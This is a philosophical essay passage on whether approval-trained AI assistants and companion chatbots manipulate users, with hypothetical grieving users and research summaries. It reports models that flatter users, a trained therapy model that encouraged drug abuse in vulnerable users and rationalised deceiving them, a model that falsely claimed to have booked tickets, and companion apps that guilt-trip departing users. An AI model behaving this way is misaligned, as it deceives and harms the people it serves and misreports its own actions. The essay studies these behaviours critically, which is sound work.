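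Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the general case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They show that, to a first approximation, training increases flattery if replies that endorse the user's stated belief score higher on average than other replies. In their computational experiments, such gaps were common and changed the system's behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing flattery. In the example, developers would subtract ln 3 (about 1.1 points) from the score for reassuring people like Martin, who would then get reassurance 20 per cent of the time, as before. If they subtracted the same amount for people like Daniel, he would still get it 97 per cent of the time.

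Training also affects how strong the assistant's reassurance is as evidence. Suppose Daniel thinks there is an even chance that he is to blame. Before training, the assistant was four times as likely to reassure him if he was blameless as if he was to blame, so its reassurance should have made him 80 per cent confident that he was blameless. After training, it is only about 1.4 times as likely, so he should be 59 per cent confident. With the penalty, he should be about 83 per cent confident. If he takes the trained assistant's reply as an impartial verdict, he gives it too much weight, even though it is correct.

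### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from users who approve of the wrong things. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate the conversations. They trained the model on these ratings over several rounds, until the ratings stopped improving.

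In the set-up closest to Martin's case, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs, and gave a thumbs up to replies that supported them. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging them and advising them on how to do it. In another set-up, it learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed.

The researchers then changed the therapy set-up so that as few as 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement. Those users' descriptions implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable users and give everyone else suitable advice. The researchers found the same pattern when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

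Their remedies did not work reliably. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some set-ups, but in the booking set-up the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage people from travelling.

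The encouragement was plainly unfitting, but the users were simulated, so no one felt encouraged. The experiment is evidence about what approval training produces, not about how real people would feel. The users who got suitable advice are in some ways more interesting, because they resemble Daniel. The model gave them good advice, and training rewarded it for this because they rated good advice highly.

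Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human approval led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes work by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives changed users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations, at least in the short term.

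### Flattery about real quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured flattery in 11 widely used models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47 per cent more than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had blamed the poster. In 51 per cent of these cases, on average, the models told the poster that they weren't at fault.

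Two experiments then tested how flattery affects people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum. Each read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. On a seven-point scale, participants who read the flattering reply rated themselves about 2 points more in the right and were about 1.5 points less willing to make amends. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The differences were smaller, about 1 point for being in the right and half a point for willingness to make amends.

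If the forum was right, participants in the first experiment ended up in an unfitting state, because they felt more innocent than the people in those disputes deserved to feel. The second experiment shows that a chatbot's verdict can change how people see their own conduct, but not which group's view was more accurate. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody independently assessed who had been at fault. They also told the comparison chatbot to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it was no more impartial than the flattering one. Some participants had presumably behaved well and ended up doubting themselves for no reason.

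An objective theorist might still find fault with what the participants attended to. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng's group found that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Someone who was in the right might therefore have a fitting sense of his innocence and still overlook something relevant about his friend.

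Participants also rated the flattering replies 9 per cent higher in quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use that chatbot again. They described the flattering and critical chatbots as objective or fair about equally often. So people who reward flattery with high ratings often don't recognise it as flattery, and Daniel may well think the assistant is impartial.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the published version of this research, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, in which a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility. None of this work was about bereavement, so applying it to Daniel and Martin involves some guesswork.

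### Companions that don't want you to leave

Some companies sell chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and they usually earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. For each app, they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell and recorded the reply. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of replies used what they call emotional manipulation, such as guilt trips or hints that the user would miss something. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

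Next, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and chose a farewell to send. The chatbot answered with one of six replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting.

| The companion's reply | Average further messages | Average further time |
|---|---|---|
| Wished the person a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Claimed to exist only for the person and begged for company | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
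| Complained that the person was leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Complained that it hadn't got an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Described grabbing the person's arm and forbade leaving | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Announced that it wanted to say one more thing | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

If a companion has no feelings to hurt, guilt about leaving it is unfitting. The study is good evidence that companies' apps guilt-trip people and that this keeps them chatting, but not that it works by producing unfitting guilt. De Freitas and his co-authors asked participants how guilty, angry, curious and entertained they had felt, and estimated how much of the extra chatting each feeling explained. Guilt explained none of it. They suggest that guilt may develop only in a longer relationship.

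Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five manipulative replies, and that anger may well have been fitting. If a chatbot forbids you to leave, you have some reason to be annoyed, and your annoyance may lead you to write back. This resembles Klenk's example of a politician who makes sexist remarks to provoke reasonable anger, except that the politician planned this effect. Curiosity helped explain the effect of "one more thing". Whether that curiosity was fitting depends on whether the companion had anything worth hearing, which the researchers did not assess.

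It is also unclear why the apps reply this way. Someone may have told the companion to be clingy, training for engagement may have made it clingy, or it may have picked up the habit from clingy characters in the novels and online conversations it learned from. A user couldn't tell which explanation was right, but the difference may matter a great deal by the influencer's standard.

### Does the assistant have an opinion?

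On Noggle's 1996 definition, the assistant acts manipulatively towards Martin only if it is trying to move him away from what it considers ideal. One could apply this definition to a machine by inferring its beliefs and intentions from its behaviour.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, count a system as intending something if we can understand it as engaging in "a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. They discuss a test from Kenton and colleagues, which asks whether the system would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The therapy model seems to pass a rough version of this test, since it gave different advice to users who would reward different things. But most of the adapting happened in training. By the time it talks to a user, it may simply have a habit of agreeing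 with people who sound gullible, without reasoning about what agreeing will achieve.

Even if the model aims at approval, it is only a cynic, like the father who never asked himself whether his daughter deserved her guilt, and it would not be a manipulator by the influencer's standard.

We could tell the assistant Martin's story as if it were about a stranger and ask whether he behaved well. If it consistently answered that he had treated his brother badly, it would be natural to attribute that view to the assistant, and what it told Martin would look like a lie. This seems the most promising way to save the influencer's standard, but it would not count Daniel as a victim, because the assistant would presumably give the same favourable verdict about him to anyone who asked.

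We might also look at the reasoning a system writes before it replies. Williams and colleagues examined a version of their therapy model that had learned to target vulnerable users. In its reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful encouragement by saying it was for the user's own good, and quite often expressed willingness to deceive him for that purpose. If we took this reasoning at face value, then by the influencer's standard we would often excuse the model as well-meaning but misguided. The researchers call it motivated reasoning produced by the training, and warn that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies.

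Klenk's account of manipulation as carelessness doesn't require an opinion about the user's state, but a machine may not be capable of carelessness either, just as a stone isn't negligent for not caring about our reasons. In a note to *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) recalls having argued that technology's inability to care about our reasons supports calling it manipulative. He is no longer sure whether that inability makes it manipulative or means that it can be neither manipulative nor non-manipulative.

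### The people who built it

A second option is to apply the influencer's standard to the designers. This works well if someone at a companion company wrote the guilt trip. He presumably doesn't believe users owe a chatbot their evening, so he is trying to make them feel guilty when he thinks they shouldn't.

The grief assistant's designers are harder to judge. They may sincerely believe that people give high ratings to replies that are good for them. By the influencer's standard, they would then be like the sincere advertiser, even though their assistant tells Martin a comforting falsehood. They lose this excuse if they learn how approval training produces flattery and carry on regardless. They then know that some users are getting comfort they don't deserve, though not which ones. Marcia Baron's view that recklessness can be enough for manipulation seems to describe them better than Noggle's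 does.

But the designers are as reckless towards Daniel as towards Martin. As with the campaign group, we still have to decide whether they manipulated Daniel or only took a risk with him. The designers may also have had no reason to expect flattery. Carroll and colleagues focus mainly on systems that learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it, although they insist that designers are still responsible for making their systems safe.

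### An incentive instead of an intention

A third option is to use the training incentive in place of intent. In Carroll and colleagues' sense, a system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. They recommend drawing a diagram of causes and effects. If a path runs from the system's action, through some feature of a person, to the system's reward, the system has an incentive to control that feature. For the grief assistant, the path runs from its reply, through Daniel's mood, to his rating.

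One advantage of this is that we can study an incentive without knowing a system's intent. But Carroll and colleagues treat incentives and intent as separate, and argue that an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may never learn to exploit the incentive it has, and an untrained system might produce a perfectly manipulative message by chance.

A bigger difficulty for the influencer's standard is that the diagram doesn't include a judgement about whether the mood is good or bad. It would look the same for Martin as for Daniel. Carroll and colleagues mention a system that chooses mathematics exercises to improve students' learning. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without one. So an incentive can replace an influencer's wish to have some effect on people, but not his judgement that the effect is bad.

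Requiring manipulation to be covert doesn't separate Daniel's case from Martin's either, because Daniel probably knows no more about the assistant's training than Martin does. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* includes this requirement, defining AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. Carroll and colleagues also suspect that manipulation has to be covert, because they think a person who knows about an influence and accepts it has been persuaded. But the requirement fits guilt trips badly, since people often see through them.

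As Carroll and colleagues describe it, Kenton and colleagues' definition of manipulation by language agents replaces the influencer's intent with a benefit to the system. The person's response must benefit the system, and there must also be a harm, such as a faulty mental state. If the mental state must actually be faulty, the definition again relies on an objective standard.

### An objective standard without a mind

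On an objective standard, Martin's comfort is faulty because he treated his brother badly, and the assistant's beliefs are irrelevant. Klenk imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg, and argues that whatever is wrong with Othello's state of mind would still be wrong. He concludes that technology can leave a person manipulated even if it has no intentions, and that a machine's lack of intentions is relevant only to whether it acts manipulatively.

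An objective theorist can't drop intentions so easily, because she needed them to explain why an honest friend's mistake, or a hymn heard through a neighbour's wall, doesn't count as manipulation. But the training incentive can replace them. The assistant flatters Martin because flattery earned good ratings, so his comfort is no accident. The theorist can then say that a system manipulates someone if it produces a faulty state in him through behaviour that its training favoured for its effect on people. A companion chatbot that is clingy only because it imitates fiction wouldn't qualify at first, but it might later if the company noticed that clinginess kept people chatting and chose to keep that version.

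This explains Martin's case without assuming that the machine has a mind. Daniel's comfort isn't faulty, though, so the theorist must either deny that the assistant manipulated him or find a fault elsewhere. Klenk rejects her assumption that a manipulated state must be faulty. He thinks a state is manipulated when an injustice explains it. The injustice to Daniel may be that he had a right to an honest opinion and got a reply selected to please him. However, Klenk doesn't count a state as manipulated if it would have arisen in similar circumstances without the injustice. His example, taken from the philosopher David Enoch, is a hostage who comes to love playing the piano in the cellar where her captors keep her. An honest friend would have told Daniel the same things and comforted him just as much, so Daniel may not count as manipulated on Klenk's account either.

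The objective theorist can instead ask how the comfort worked. Daniel may have felt better because the reply reminded him of his weekly visits, in which case his relief is based on what he did. He may have felt better because he trusted the assistant's verdict, in which case his relief is poorly founded, since the assistant would probably have told him the same thing if he had been to blame. He may also have believed that the assistant was sorry for him. If it wasn't, and the belief consoled him, the influence worked through a mistake about the speaker, as Iago's lie did.

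Comfort can also work without giving someone a reason to feel better, as a hot bath might have done for Daniel. Unlike guilt, feeling soothed need not present anything as true, so it may not need a basis. If only the reply's gentle tone helped him, it is hard to find fault with his state or with how he came to be in it.

Daniel might get some idea of what had comforted him if he read what the assistant wrote to Martin. He should feel less comforted if he had been relying on its opinion of him, but Martin's conversation would give him no reason to feel worse if he had been thinking of his visits.
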